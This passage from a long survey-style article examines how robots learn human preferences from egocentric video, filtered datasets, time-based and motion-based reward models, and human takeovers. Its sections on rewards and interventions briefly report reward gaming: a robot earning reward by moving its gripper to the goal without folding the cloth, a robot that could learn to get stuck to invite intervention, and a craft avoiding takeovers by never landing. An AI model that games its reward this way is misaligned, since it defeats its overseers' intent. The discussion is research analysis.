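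Researchers disagree about how much of this reaches the finished model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten reward models, which score answers during post-training, and found that they inherit values from the language models they are built on. A bias in the pretraining data could therefore affect the scoring that is supposed to correct it. But *It's the humans, not the data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compared seven models before and after post-training and traced their geopolitical bias to post-training. *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* (Sun, Conmy and Engels) found that safety-related values in one open model rose during one stage of post-training and fell during the next.

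Post-training can't easily restore the views of people missing from both stages. Zhang Li may never publish a page about sewing, and if she did, a quality filter might drop it. Footage from her head camera may be a weaker guide to her preferences than an essay, but it could be the only record of them a model receives.

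## How well do robots learn from video that nobody selected?

Adding raw head-camera footage to a robot's training can make the robot worse. In the most direct test so far, *Ego Guidance* (2026) compared a model trained on robot recordings alone with one trained on the same recordings plus unfiltered video from Ego4D, an academic collection of daily-life video. The model trained with the extra video did worse at tasks in unfamiliar conditions. When the researchers kept only the Ego4D clips with a steady camera and a visible hand, about a quarter of the hours, the model did better than the one trained on robot recordings alone.

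Ego4D isn't purely passive, since the people wearing the cameras agreed to record. But they wore them through ordinary life, for an average of 3.9 hours each according to Amirian and colleagues, so they probably didn't choose most of those minutes individually.

### Learning from video without recorded actions

A robot policy usually learns from recordings that pair what a robot saw with the movements it made. Ego4D has no usable record of how the wearers' hands moved, so a robot can't simply copy them. The Ego Guidance model learns from the video in another way. It has a shared part, a vision-language model that reads the camera image and a short instruction, and two branches that use the shared part's output. The action branch predicts the robot's next movements, while the prediction branch predicts what the camera will see about half a second later. Training tries to reduce

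loss on robot recordings = action error + prediction error

loss on human video = prediction error

The two branches have no direct connection, so human video can improve the robot's movements only by changing the shared part. For example, to predict the next half second of someone slicing a cucumber, the shared part must track the knife, the hand and the cucumber. Tracking these also helps a robot pick up the cucumber. The researchers remove the prediction branch before the robot runs.

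The model predicts a summary of the future image, computed by an existing vision model, rather than each pixel. With the best such summary, the robot succeeded in 76.2% of tests under changed conditions, compared with 60.0% when the model predicted a code designed for reconstructing the image. Predicting roughly what will be where seems to help a robot more than predicting exact textures.

### Steady cameras and visible hands

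The researchers cut Ego4D's 3,976 hours into five-second clips and applied two filters. The first measured how the image shifts between frames and kept clips where at least 85% of the checks found limited, reliably measured motion, which left 1,893 hours. The second kept clips where at least a tenth of the sampled frames showed a hand filling between 2% and 50% of the picture, without a long gap. After both filters, 975 hours remained.

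Amirian and colleagues trained a model on this video together with 230 hours of robot recordings, fine-tuned it on simulated tasks, and tested it with changes such as new lighting, backgrounds and object positions. The steady-camera filter alone helped a little at most, and adding the hand filter gave the best result. Finer quality filters didn't help further. They report small differences, of about one to two percentage points.

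A likely reason for the harm is that much of the raw video is unpredictable. If the wearer turns towards a noise, the next half second of video depends on what is behind them, which the model has never seen. Each training step also used as many human clips as robot samples, so with raw video, the filters would have rejected about three quarters of the human clips used. The result shows that the average raw clip was a poor use of training time, but some rejected clips may still have been useful.

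A clip can fail these filters and still contain strong behavioural evidence of what people care about. Someone who puts down a knife to comfort a crying child swings the camera around and may take both hands out of view. The test counted only completed tasks, so it would not have measured anything the model learned from that clip about what matters to people.

The researchers had also selected the robot recordings, keeping only successful attempts that contained movement and had a valid instruction. So someone had decided what counted as success before training began. All the results in this section depend on similar judgements, because the robots get their goals from instructions and from demonstrations that a lab chose to record.

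On a real two-armed robot, the Ego Guidance model completed 20 of 50 trials, compared with 22 for π0.5, a strong policy pretrained on much more robot data. The real-robot tests didn't include a version without human video, so we can't tell how much of that performance came from the video.

### Human video against robot recordings

*HumanScale* seems to contradict these results. In that June 2026 paper, Ma and colleagues reported that egocentric video was better for pretraining than an equal number of hours of real-robot data.

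Ma and colleagues took 5,000 hours of each. Software estimated where the hands were in the human video and converted their movements into those of a robot gripper, which gave the video approximate action labels. They then pretrained the same model on each set and post-trained both versions on 1,500 demonstrations of 15 robot tasks. They measured how far the predicted actions were from the real ones in new recordings of those 15 tasks and of 25 other tasks. Lower errors are better. The top row is calculated from the percentages they report.

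| Pretraining | Error on the 15 tasks | Error on 25 new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Neither source | about 0.0103 | about 0.0268 |
| 5,000 hours of robot recordings | 0.0071 | 0.0254 |
| 5,000 hours of egocentric video | 0.0067 | 0.0204 |

Pretraining on egocentric video therefore reduced the error by about 6% on familiar tasks and 20% on new ones, compared with pretraining on robot recordings. The paper's summary gives larger figures, with a 24% lower error and success rates 52.5% and 90% higher on a real robot. Those figures compare egocentric pretraining with neither kind of pretraining, although the summary presents them as improvements over robot data.

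The success figures are also differences in percentage points. With familiar objects, the model pretrained on egocentric video succeeded 92.5% of the time, compared with 40.0% for the model with neither kind of pretraining. With new objects, the rates were 90.0% and 0%. Ma and colleagues never ran the model pretrained on robot recordings on a real robot, so these trials don't show that human video works better than robot data.

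Ma, Li and colleagues, a group with the same lead author, repeated the comparison in *Open-HumanWAM* (November 2026) and measured completed tasks. They post-trained each model on 50 simulated tabletop tasks and then changed the surroundings. The table shows how often the robots succeeded.

| Pretraining | New backgrounds and tabletops | Also new lighting, clutter and table height |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 hours of robot recordings | 45.6% | 22.4% |
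| 1,000 hours of egocentric video | 48.2% | 25.9% |
| 5,000 hours of egocentric video | 52.3% | 27.6% |

A thousand hours of recordings of people working were more useful than five thousand hours of recordings of robots working. But with only 100 hours of each, the robot recordings did slightly better in both kinds of changed surroundings.

### Why this doesn't settle the question

These experiments compare data from humans with data from robots, not unselected video with selected video. HumanScale's egocentric video came from HumanNet, which consists mostly of clips that people filmed and posted online. Ma and colleagues picked 5,000 hours for their variety of objects, skills and places. So people chose what to film, what to publish and what to put in the training set. The human video in the Open-HumanWAM comparison seems to come from a different dataset, EgoSuite-Open100K, which people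 recorded with head cameras. But the researchers filtered it for visible hands, steady motion and activity, and added new tasks and scenes as they increased the hours.

A lab also chose each task in the robot recordings and paid an operator to perform it, often in the same few rooms, so those recordings were not passive either. They also differed from the human video in ways unrelated to selection. A robot arm moves more slowly than a person and pauses more between movements. In HumanScale, 100 hours of human video contained about 45,000 movement sequences, compared with about 8,000 in 100 hours of robot recordings. Human video probably did better because showing more actions in more places outweighed the disadvantage of showing a human body instead of a robot's.

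To isolate the effect of selection, researchers would need recordings of the same people in the same rooms. They could train one model on continuous footage and another on an equal number of hours that the wearers chose. Ego Guidance comes closest to this comparison, but software chose its clips based on camera motion and hands.

The models had also already learned from other data before they saw any of the recordings in these comparisons. The Ego Guidance model started as a general vision-language model, and the HumanScale and Open-HumanWAM models started as a general video generator. Even a model trained this way on purely passive footage might therefore get much of its understanding of people from that earlier training.

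### What more hours buy

Companies are betting that very large amounts of egocentric video will make robots capable. There is good evidence that more hours help. *EgoScale* (2026) trained a robot model on 20,854 hours of egocentric video labelled with hand actions, and found that the model's error fell by a nearly constant amount each time the hours doubled. NVIDIA's project page for EgoScale reports an R² of 0.9983 for this trend, where 1 would be a perfect fit, and says that robots also completed more of their tasks as the hours increased.

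Open-HumanWAM found a similar pattern in completed tasks:

success rate = a + b · log₁₀(hours)

With new backgrounds and tabletops, each tenfold increase in hours of video added about 16 percentage points to the success rate. The first such gain took 900 more hours, from 100 to 1,000, and the second took another 9,000. Measured success rose from 25.2% at 100 hours to 58.1% at 10,000.

By this formula, keeping only a quarter of the hours would lose roughly 10 points if the rejected footage were as useful as the rest. Filtering is worthwhile only if the remaining clips are, on average, enough better to make up for that loss. Raw footage can also compete on cost, because an hour that nobody has to check is cheaper than an hour that passes several filters.

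The largest published test comes from Dyna Robotics, an American robot company. In August 2026, Dyna Robotics (2026) announced DYNA-2, a world-action model trained on more than a million hours of egocentric video. *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* gives the results for 14 tasks after post-training on robot data:

| Hours of human video | Average score |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% |
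| 10,000 | 28% |
| 100,000 | 45% |
| 1,000,000 | 53% |

The company says performance improves with every added hour, without plateaus. The average score did keep rising, but the last tenfold increase in hours added 8 points, compared with 17 for the one before. Individual skills can improve more suddenly. Turning a key in a lockbox stayed at 0% up to 100,000 hours and reached 90% at a million. A company that stopped at 100,000 hours might have concluded that human video could not teach this skill.

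Other developers are also quickly increasing the amount of video they train on. In April, NVIDIA (2026) released GR00T N1.7, trained on more than 20,000 hours of egocentric video. By November, its successor, GR00T 2, had used about twenty times as much.

Human video still doesn't replace robot data. When Ma and colleagues added 45,900 hours of human video to 14,600 hours of robot recordings in Open-HumanWAM, success on 20 real tasks without further training rose from 20.0% to 30.5%. That is a large relative improvement, but the robot failed more than two thirds of the time.

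These curves plot how well robots move against the amount of footage they learn from. A robot could learn to open any lock from a million hours of people opening locks and still not learn whose locks it may open.

### Whole actions, captions and variety

Filtering is only part of how developers prepare video. In *EgoStudy*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) kept the robot data fixed and varied how they prepared the human video. They started with about 18,000 hours of raw video and ended with about 1,850. They mainly measured the error in predicting where a robot's wrists would move.

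Cutting recordings into complete actions reduced this error for two kinds of model and two sets of robot tests. Yuan and colleagues suggest that instructions are easier to match to movements when a clip has a recognisable goal and a visible ending. Such a clip also shows more clearly what the person was trying to achieve. If a recording stops while a shirt is half folded, it doesn't show whether the person wanted the shirt folded or was looking for a stain.

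Detailed captions also helped. Yuan and colleagues compared them with two-word captions such as "fold shirt", which leaves out how to fold the shirt and where it should end up. A vision-language model generated the detailed captions from the clips, so the wearers didn't have to explain what they were doing or why. But this means that the purposes described in the captions were inferred from the video and may be wrong.

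Using all of the filtered human video instead of 1% of it reduced the error in wrist position by 10% to 20%, depending on the model and test, but didn't consistently improve predictions of finger positions or wrist rotation. That could matter for learning people's standards. When Zhang Li, the seamstress, feels along a seam for a loose stitch, the movement of her fingertips provides most of the evidence of what she's checking for.

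Researchers disagree about how much variety matters. Yuan and colleagues found that training on human video from a single source gave 2.8 to 5.7 times as much error as training on a similar amount of mixed video. But Ego Guidance compared equal-sized sets of clips with more or less variety in their scenes, objects and actions, and found no consistent benefit from variety.

In *Ego4WAM*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared adding more hours of the same tasks with adding new tasks. They trained one series of models on 1,000 to 4,000 hours of the same 500 common tasks, and another on up to 6,000 tasks and 12,000 hours. On a simulated benchmark, increasing the common-task video from 1,000 to 4,000 hours raised the score for long tasks from 12.0 to 16.2. The second series needed 12,000 hours to reach the same score, and its precision fell as the tasks became rarer. Sun and colleagues recommend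 covering common behaviour well before adding rare tasks.

This is moderately good news for passive capture, since an always-on camera records plenty of common behaviour. But rare behaviour can be important for values. For example, people seldom have to choose between finishing a job and helping someone who has fallen, but a robot working among them should make that choice correctly.

### Footage that fits the robot's task

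Video made for a particular purpose can be very useful. Sun and colleagues trained a real robot to put objects in a basket. With robot demonstrations alone, it succeeded 60% of the time with familiar objects and 10% with new ones. Adding human demonstrations that included the new objects raised success with those objects to 60%. The people in these recordings knew what the robot had to learn, so this data is more like a lesson than a record of ordinary life.

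Software can also pick out useful clips after recording. *SiMDex* (Lin, Ohkawa et al., 2026) searched about 32 million short samples of human video for hand positions, instructions and movements similar to those in its robot demonstrations. A robot trained with the best matches, less than 5% of the samples, succeeded 61.7% of the time, compared with 47.7% when trained with an equal number of random samples.

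That effect is much larger than the one in Ego Guidance, and it shows how narrowly "useful" can be defined. A clip of someone tightening a shelf's screws with a screwdriver is useful if the robot has to use a drill. A clip of the same person checking whether the shelf is level may match none of the robot's movements, although it shows why they were tightening the screws.

Whether a clip counts as poor also depends on how the model learns. A policy that only imitates needs good examples, because it also copies mistakes. A model that also learns how actions change a scene can use some bad examples. For instance, a dropped cup shows what happens when a grip is too loose. *LDA-1B* (2026) describes a model of this kind. During fine-tuning, it gained 10% from data that included 30% low-quality attempts, which developers would usually discard.

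Sun and colleagues also kept clips in which software couldn't track the hands reliably, dropping the action labels, as long as the clips still showed a usable interaction. They pretrained a model to predict video alone, using 15,000 hours of footage, about 3,000 of them from this less strictly filtered pool. Average success on the simulated benchmark rose from 3.15% to 9.45%. Training on both video and actions without this pretraining reached 6.42%.

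Open-HumanWAM got a much less favourable result for video without action labels. After training on 1,000 hours, a model that learned only to predict video succeeded 13.0% of the time with new backgrounds and tabletops. When about half of the same video also had hand-motion labels, success rose to 34.8%. Sun and colleagues used 15 times as much video, which may explain part of the disagreement, but the models and tests differed too. If Open-HumanWAM's result is typical, developers will have a strong reason to discard footage in which software can't follow the hands.

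### What the filters discard

Even when a head camera records all day, the people who prepare its footage choose what to keep based on their purposes. HubEgo-100K, for example, uses filters that keep only footage of hands working on the named task. Software removes anything filmed while the phone was not on the wearer's head. Two models label which hands are visible in one frame per second, and the whole recording is discarded if the hands are mostly out of view.

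To protect privacy, Amirian and colleagues cut any footage that shows a child, a face or a private document, plus five extra seconds around it. Software then evens out the hours across 56 kinds of task and adds descriptions. They also remove all sound and any care task performed on another person.

Many of these rules protect people who never agreed to appear in training data, but together they remove much of what would show how the wearer treats others. The table gives examples of what several filters could remove. Its last two rows are about *ZEGO* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which applied similar rules to published web videos.

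| Rule | Reason for the rule | What it could remove |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the named task (HubEgo-100K) | Robots need examples of the task | Holding a door for someone with a heavy box |
| Keep recordings with visible hands (HubEgo-100K) | Robots learn from what hands do | Standing back to judge the work |
| Cut faces and children (HubEgo-100K) | Privacy | Slowing down because a child is nearby |
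| Remove sound (HubEgo-100K) | Privacy | A warning, an apology, or "Is this all right?" |
| Remove care of another person (HubEgo-100K) | Privacy | Loosening a grip when a patient winces |
| Trim inactive stretches (Open-HumanWAM) | They repeat the same image | Hesitating before an irreversible cut |
| Cut still hands (ZEGO) | They show little movement | Holding a ring up to the light to inspect it |
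| Cut talking to the camera (ZEGO) | It contains no handling of objects | Explaining why a repair is unsafe |

Some of the discarded footage is as uninformative as developers assume, such as an hour of someone staring at a wall on a break. None of these papers measures how often the removed footage contains checking, courtesy or care, so we don't know how much of that behavior is lost.

The filters are more likely to keep evidence about how a job should turn out. If Zhang Li unpicks a crooked seam, they would probably keep the clip because her hands are visible, moving and on task. Footage of her stopping the machine because a colleague has reached across the table is less likely to end up in the training data.

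ZEGO's filters make published video more like footage from a work camera. Pan and colleagues ran about 900,000 searches, which returned roughly 230 million candidate videos, and estimate that about 0.54% of the material survived all the filters. The filters removed most talking and gesturing, along with any stretch in which the hands stayed still for three seconds or more. If someone filming a bicycle repair spent half the video explaining which mistakes to avoid, filtering would remove most of the explanation and leave mainly hands turning bolts.

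The people who made these videos still chose the repair and decided to publish it, so some evidence of selection remains. But much of the explanation is gone, and in the experiments on training text, explanations had the clearest effect on models' choices. Developers who replace work-camera footage with web video may therefore gain fewer value signals than they expect if they apply the same filters to both.

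Cuts can also mislead a model that doesn't account for them. Suppose careful workers inspect 70% of the joints they make, and careless workers 10%. A filter that cuts footage of still hands removes every inspection. The model is then given the filtered video of a careful worker making five joints. If it treats the video as complete, each joint appears uninspected, which is three times as likely for a careless worker (90%) as for a careful one (30%). Starting from even odds, the model will put the odds that the worker is careless at about 240 to 1 after five joints.

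Developers could reduce this error by marking each cut with its length and the reason for it. HubEgo-100K already lets users work out the length, because its catalogue gives each episode's start and end times in the original recording. A user can see that four minutes are missing between two episodes of bricklaying, but not whether the bricklayer spent them checking the wall, helping someone or having lunch.

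## Can a reward be learned from unannotated video?

A robot that improves through practice, unlike one that only copies people, needs a reward function to score its attempts. Writing one by hand for each task is slow, so researchers have tried to learn one from video of people. Most methods for video assume that the last frame of a clip shows what the person wanted, and value each earlier frame by how close it is to the end. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the goal from the person's behaviour.

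### Counting the frames to the goal

Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, applied this idea to daily-life video with a method called VIP. Every frame before the goal costs one point, so in its simplest form

value of a frame = −(number of frames left until the goal)

VIP learned from about 72,000 short Ego4D clips, each 10 to 150 frames long, to turn images into lists of numbers. The distance between two lists reflects how far apart in time the images are. A person sets a robot a task by supplying a picture of the finished result, and the robot earns reward when its camera view gets closer to that picture.

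With 20 demonstrations per task, a robot folded a towel in 9 of 10 attempts when this reward determined how closely it copied each moment, and in 2 of 10 when it copied every moment equally. VIP's training video contained no robots, so it had learned something useful about how tasks unfold from ordinary video.

Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *TimeRewarder*, compare pairs of frames instead of measuring the distance to a goal picture. For frames number u and v in a clip of T frames, their model learns to predict

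d = (v − u) / (T − 1)

In a clip of 101 frames, going from frame 20 to frame 45 counts as 0.25 of the task. Training also includes the same pair in reverse order, labelled −0.25, which teaches the model what losing progress might look like. When the robot practises, its reward at each step is the predicted progress from its previous view to its current one.

Liu and colleagues tested this on ten simulated tasks, such as opening a drawer, with 100 videos of each. Their reward led to the best results on nine tasks, and it also beat a hand-written reward on nine. However, the robot got a separate signal whenever it completed a task, so it didn't have to learn what counted as finished from the video alone.

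They also tried video of people on three of the tasks. Training on 20 human videos or on a single simulated video gave low success rates, but training on both worked much better.

Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, adapted Qwen3-VL, a general vision-language model, to judge many tasks. They used 24 datasets: 20 of real-robot recordings, two of video of people handling objects, and two from simulations. They took 11 evenly spaced frames from each episode and labelled them in order from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. They trained three separate models. One estimates progress on this scale, another decides whether the task is complete, and the third picks which of two frames is closer to the goal.

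The progress model's estimates were within 0.2 of the label 51% of the time, compared with 42% for Qwen3-VL without the extra training. The training hardly improved judgements of whether a task was complete, which were right 69% of the time with or without it. In simulation, practice with the progress reward raised a robot's success rate from 55.6% to 58.9%, a gain about the size of the variation between test runs.

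The results on real robots were better. Wu and colleagues recorded 60 attempts at each of four tasks, had a model score them, and retrained the robot mostly on the high-scoring attempts. The table shows success rates over 60 trials per task.

| Task | Before retraining | Scored by ordinary Qwen3-VL | Scored by the progress model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a toy giraffe in a bowl | 38.3% | 45.0% | 56.7% |
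| Stack a can on a cube | 43.3% | 31.7% | 55.0% |
| Open a drawer | 46.7% | 18.3% | 61.7% |
| Pull out a tissue | 8.3% | 95.0% | 88.3% |

The progress model helped on all four tasks, whereas ordinary Qwen3-VL made the robot worse at two. Time labels can therefore teach a model to recognise useful attempts, even though its individual estimates are often far from correct.

### Choices hidden in unlabelled clips

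Liu and colleagues call their videos passive because they contain no record of the actions, but someone still chose what to film. Scripts already able to do the tasks generated the simulated videos, and the researchers collected the human ones for the experiment. Wu and colleagues call their videos unlabelled because nobody scored individual frames, but each episode came with a description of its task, and they relied on episodes that showed a success or a demonstration.

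So someone had already decided what each clip should show and where it should end. Time works as a label only if the clip starts when the task starts, ends in success and contains little else.

Suppose a clip of someone opening a stuck jar starts 60 frames before the lid comes off. The first frame has a value of −60. If the person stops halfway through to answer the phone for 40 frames, every frame before the call loses 40 points. The first frame's value falls to −100, although the jar is no harder to open. Frames after the call keep their values.

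VIP gives distant frames less weight, which reduces the error but doesn't remove it. With VIP's settings, the call would still lower the first frame's value from about −35 to −43. Labels that measure progress from 0 to 1 have a similar problem. They rise from 0.3 to 0.7 during the call, so 40% of the labeled progress toward opening the jar happens while the person is on the phone.

A few phone calls wouldn't do much harm in a large dataset. If one clip in 20 contained such a call, the average value of the first frame would be −62. But an uncut hour has no meaningful last frame. If the recording happens to stop while the person is looking for their keys, the method treats the whole hour, including the jar, as progress towards looking for keys.

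Ma and colleagues, who built VIP, note that a random 50-frame snippet of Ego4D may not show a task from beginning to end. VIP learned from such snippets anyway. It probably learned which events tend to follow others in everyday life, which doesn't require every snippet to end at a real goal. A person then specified the robot's goal by supplying a picture of it.

A fixed penalty per frame also assumes that the person wanted only to finish as soon as possible. The values would be exactly the same if they had spent those 40 frames checking the jar for mould instead of talking on the phone. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) similarly point out in their survey of this research, *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, that careful alignment or searching can produce a long stretch with no visible progress. A model has to distinguish that from doing nothing useful.

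### Rewarding the right motion

*Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (Verghese and Atkeson, 2026) replaces the countdown with a model trained on human video to predict where points on the relevant objects will move next. When the robot tries the task, software tracks the same kinds of points and rewards the robot when their movement matches the prediction.

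For one point, let p be the predicted movement between two frames and q the movement that actually happened. Both are arrows with a direction and a length. The reward at that step adds up the agreement over all the points:

r = Σ max( (p · q) / (‖p‖ ‖q‖), 0 )

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the arrows. If a microwave door moves exactly as predicted, each point on it scores 1. A point that moves 60 degrees away from the predicted direction scores 0.5, and one that moves at a right angle or backwards scores 0. The formula divides by the arrows' lengths, so only direction counts, and a door that the robot eases open can score the same as one it yanks.

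In the jar example, the phone call now spoils only the 40 frames it covers. The label for each of the other frames is where the jar and lid went next, which doesn't depend on how long the person later spent on the phone. The call does change one of the model's inputs for those frames, their position in the clip as a fraction of its length, but not the movement the model has to predict.

Verghese and Atkeson compared their motion reward with VIP's reward on two simulated tasks. The two rewards worked about equally well for opening a cabinet, but the motion reward was clearly better for opening a microwave, where it nearly matched a hand-written reward. They then gave a real robot 100 practice attempts at each of three tasks, which took an hour to an hour and a half. The table shows average success rates over three training runs.

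| Task | Before practice | Practice with VIP's reward | Practice with the motion reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave | 45.0% | 23.3% | 76.7% |
| Fold a cloth | 45.0% | 8.3% | 73.3% |
| Wipe a counter | 40.0% | 21.7% | 56.7% |

Practising with VIP's reward made the robot worse at all three tasks. In one run, it skipped picking up the corner of the cloth, moved its gripper straight to where the fold should end, and stopped there. Its camera view presumably looked enough like the goal picture to earn reward, although the cloth was still flat. In another attempt, the robot missed the microwave's handle but pulled back anyway. VIP gave it some reward, while the motion reward gave none because the door hadn't moved.

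These are large differences, but they don't show that interruptions caused VIP's problems. Both failures came from rewarding the robot's position instead of what happened to the object. VIP is also a general model that accepts any goal picture, whereas Verghese and Atkeson trained a separate model for each task. A direct test would train both methods on the same clips with and without interruptions.

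The method still depends on human choices. Verghese and Atkeson found their clips by searching Ego4D and a kitchen dataset for labels that matched the task, although they had some success with a search that doesn't need labels. They specified which objects mattered and trimmed stretches where those objects were out of view. The robot started with 10 demonstrations of each real task and 20 of each simulated one.

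The researchers also had to give the robot an incentive to finish. In early tests, completing the task ended the attempt and stopped the reward, so the robot kept handling the objects instead. The researchers fixed this by subtracting one from every reward, which made the highest possible reward at each step zero. The predicted motions had captured how people move a microwave door, but not that people open it once and then stop.

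### Failures, retries and long recordings

Suppose Zhang Li, the seamstress, spends 30 frames sewing a seam crookedly, 20 unpicking it and 30 sewing it again. Labels based on elapsed time would rise from 0 to about 0.38 while she sews the crooked seam and keep rising while she unpicks it. A model trained on these labels would learn that making the mistake and correcting it are both progress, so the value signal in the correction would be lost.

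*Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) begins to address this problem, starting with about 100,000 raw records of robots at work, including failures. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, marked where progress stalled, reversed or recovered. Without seeing the model's answers, people annotated the recordings that were kept, and other reviewers settled disagreements. For one source of 8,146 recordings, the model and the people agreed on the main type of event 88% of the time.

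If a robot drops a cup and picks it up again, nobody has to decide what percentage of the task is complete after the drop. The training only requires that

progress after the drop < progress before the drop
progress after the drop < progress after the recovery

Successful recordings without such events still get labels based on time, and these labels set the overall scale. After 30 minutes of practice with this reward, real robots succeeded 60.0% of the time at three precise insertion tasks. They succeeded 23.3% of the time when rewarded only for success, and 37.8% with *Robometer* (2026), which learns partly by comparing whole attempts. Comparing whole attempts lets a model learn from failures that have no progress scores, but it doesn't show where an attempt went wrong.

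Other researchers also use annotation to learn from mistakes. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) keeps time labels for most of a recording but also marks the points where the robot retries. *RoboFailAtlas* (2026) uses 29,500 annotated attempts at 50 tasks. According to Zhang and colleagues, people can label what is hard to infer from time, such as whether a grip is stable or a contact acceptable, and can also express unstated preferences about behaviour. However, annotation is expensive, and annotators may disagree. Less tidy recordings have so far needed more human judgement, which removes some of the savings from collecting them passively.

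In long recordings, it can be unclear where each task ends. *DreamDojo* (2026) describes a model that counts the steps to the next subtask boundary instead of to the end of the recording. The last frame is therefore not treated as the only goal, but the boundaries come from written descriptions of the subtasks.

*RARM* (2026) comes closer to learning from unprepared footage, because its model trains on natural video without task labels or curated demonstrations. The model learns to compare movements by matching clips from the same short stretch of a video and separating them from clips taken elsewhere in that video, from other videos, or from the same stretch played backwards. A person then supplies the goal by recording one demonstration of the task. The robot earns reward when the model is confident that the robot's recent movements have advanced along that demonstration.

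### Are these preferences?

Verghese and Atkeson describe their method as modelling human preferences, by which they mean how people tend to make objects move at each step of a task. These preferences are a real but narrow value signal, since they can distinguish someone who wants a microwave door open from someone who wants it shut. Similarly, a model that learns to recognize a finished seam has learned part of what people want from sewing.

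These rewards don't show whether anyone should do the task, or for whom. Suppose one person opens an office microwave to heat soup for a sick colleague, and another opens it to steal that colleague's lunch. The door moves the same way, so the motion model learns the same thing from both clips. The door's movement is no evidence either way about whether people care about their colleagues. A longer recording might reveal the difference, but the researchers would cut the extra footage because the microwave is out of view.

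These rewards can also miss harm to other people, because neither the motion reward nor VIP measures whether an object matters to anyone. The motion reward tracks only the chosen objects, so it doesn't change if the robot knocks someone's glass off the counter while opening the door. VIP compares the whole image with the goal picture, so the missing glass might lower its reward a little, but so might a harmless change to the background.

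Higher success rates don't show whether a model has learned these broader values. Zhang and colleagues warn that a robot can improve even if its reward doesn't measure progress accurately, because success also depends on how the robot explores and learns. *RoboValue* (2026), a benchmark for these models, notes that some rate how complete a task is, while others estimate how far it has advanced. Neither score measures whether completing the task would be good.

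The phone call may be the best evidence of values in the jar clip. The person could have let the phone ring but put the jar down to answer it. If the caller was their child's school, that choice suggests they care more about the child than about lunch. Time-based labels treat the call as a delay, and the motion model treats it as 40 frames of noise. A robot trained with either reward would earn nothing for putting down the jar to help someone.

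## What do machine logs and telemetry say about preferences?

Suppose the factory gives Zhang Li, the seamstress, a sewing machine that feeds the cloth by itself. The machine logs its motor speed, every press of the pedal, and every time she hits the stop button because the feeder is pulling a seam crooked. *Telemetry* is the engineers' term for such automatic records of how a machine runs and how people use it.

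The motor speeds provide little evidence of what people want beyond the aims of the machine's designers. If the feeder slows at every curve, an engineer thought curves needed care, and ten thousand more curves only repeat that decision. The pedal presses are ordinary behavioural evidence, like the footage from the operator's head camera. When she hits the stop button, the log records that she rejected something the machine was doing, and exactly when.

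### What a takeover implies

Jeon and colleagues treat switching a robot off as a choice between two options. The person can do nothing and let the robot continue along its planned path, or switch it off so that it stays where it is.

Suppose a robot is about to wipe a table that has a half-finished jigsaw on it. A clean table is worth 2 points, stopping is worth 0, and β is 1. Wrecking the jigsaw subtracts 5 points for someone who cares about it and nothing for someone who doesn't. The choice formula from the vase example gives the first person a 0.95 probability of stopping the robot and the second a 0.12 probability, so a single press of the stop button is evidence, by about 8 to 1, that the person cares about the jigsaw.

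A *correction*, in which the person pushes the robot's arm as it moves, reveals more than pressing the off switch, which doesn't show what the robot should have done instead. The options are now all the pushes the person could have given. To score each one, Jeon and colleagues bend the planned path smoothly through the position the arm was pushed to, keeping the path's start and end fixed. Lifting the arm over the jigsaw suggests that the person prefers the new path to the planned one and to one that lifts the arm twice as high. But all the bent paths end in the same place, so the push isn't evidence of whether the person wants the robot to get there. If they could have pushed the arm but switched the robot off instead, they may not have wanted the table wiped at all.

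### Why people take over

These calculations assume that people react to what the robot is about to do. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar et al., 2026) tested a similar assumption with eight people who supervised a simulated robot as it learned three tasks. The robot's individual actions were about as good when people intervened as when they didn't. People tended to step in after the robot had made no progress for a while or had lost progress.

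A person who takes over may therefore be judging what the robot did over the last several seconds. In the jigsaw example, the person might have pressed the button because the robot had been hovering over the table for a minute. If the robot attributed the takeover to the movement it was about to make, it would learn to avoid the wrong behaviour.

By the researchers' estimates, the corrections were also worse than ordinary human demonstrations, and the trained robot often ended up favoring different actions. Both the robot and the people succeeded about 70% to 80% of the time, so the researchers think the robot and the people had often found different solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or the right. A correction shows one acceptable way to continue, but the person might like others just as much.

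Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore give the robot a bonus for the actions people take during a takeover, without forcing it to copy them exactly. If this bonus also raised the value of the moments before the takeover, the robot could learn to get stuck so that someone would step in. They prevent this by leaving the bonus out of the robot's estimates of future reward. Their method achieved success rates 10% to 50% higher than those of competing methods.

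Other researchers interpret the same event differently. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), a system called Sirius treats takeovers both as examples to copy and as evidence of how far people trust the robot. Another system, RLIF, treats the start of a takeover as a punishment and doesn't assume that the person's correction was good.

Punishment alone leaves the goal unclear. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) gives the example of a craft learning to land, which can avoid takeovers by landing well or by never going near the ground.

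### Robots trained with corrections

In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the robotics company Physical Intelligence combined corrections with other human feedback to train robots to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. People judged whether each attempt succeeded. In some attempts, an expert watched and took over by teleoperation when something went wrong.

A second model learns from these judgements to predict how many steps remain until success, much like the countdown in VIP but with a large penalty for failure. The researchers use its predictions to tag each action as good or bad, but always tag human corrections as good. They train the robot on all the actions, including the bad ones.

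With this practice data, the robots completed more than twice as many espressos and items of varied laundry per hour as they had after training on demonstrations, and failed about half as often. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight.

It is unclear how much of this improvement came from the corrections. The researchers used none on T-shirts and shorts, and the robots still completed 50% more items per hour. In another test without corrections, a robot learned to fold a T-shirt with its collar facing up and succeeded 97% of the time. Someone had to decide that the collar should face up and judge the attempts by that standard, so the value signal came from those judgements. Amin and colleagues write that corrections mostly help with large mistakes. Experts can't intervene with consistent quality or improve subtler things such as the robot's overall speed.

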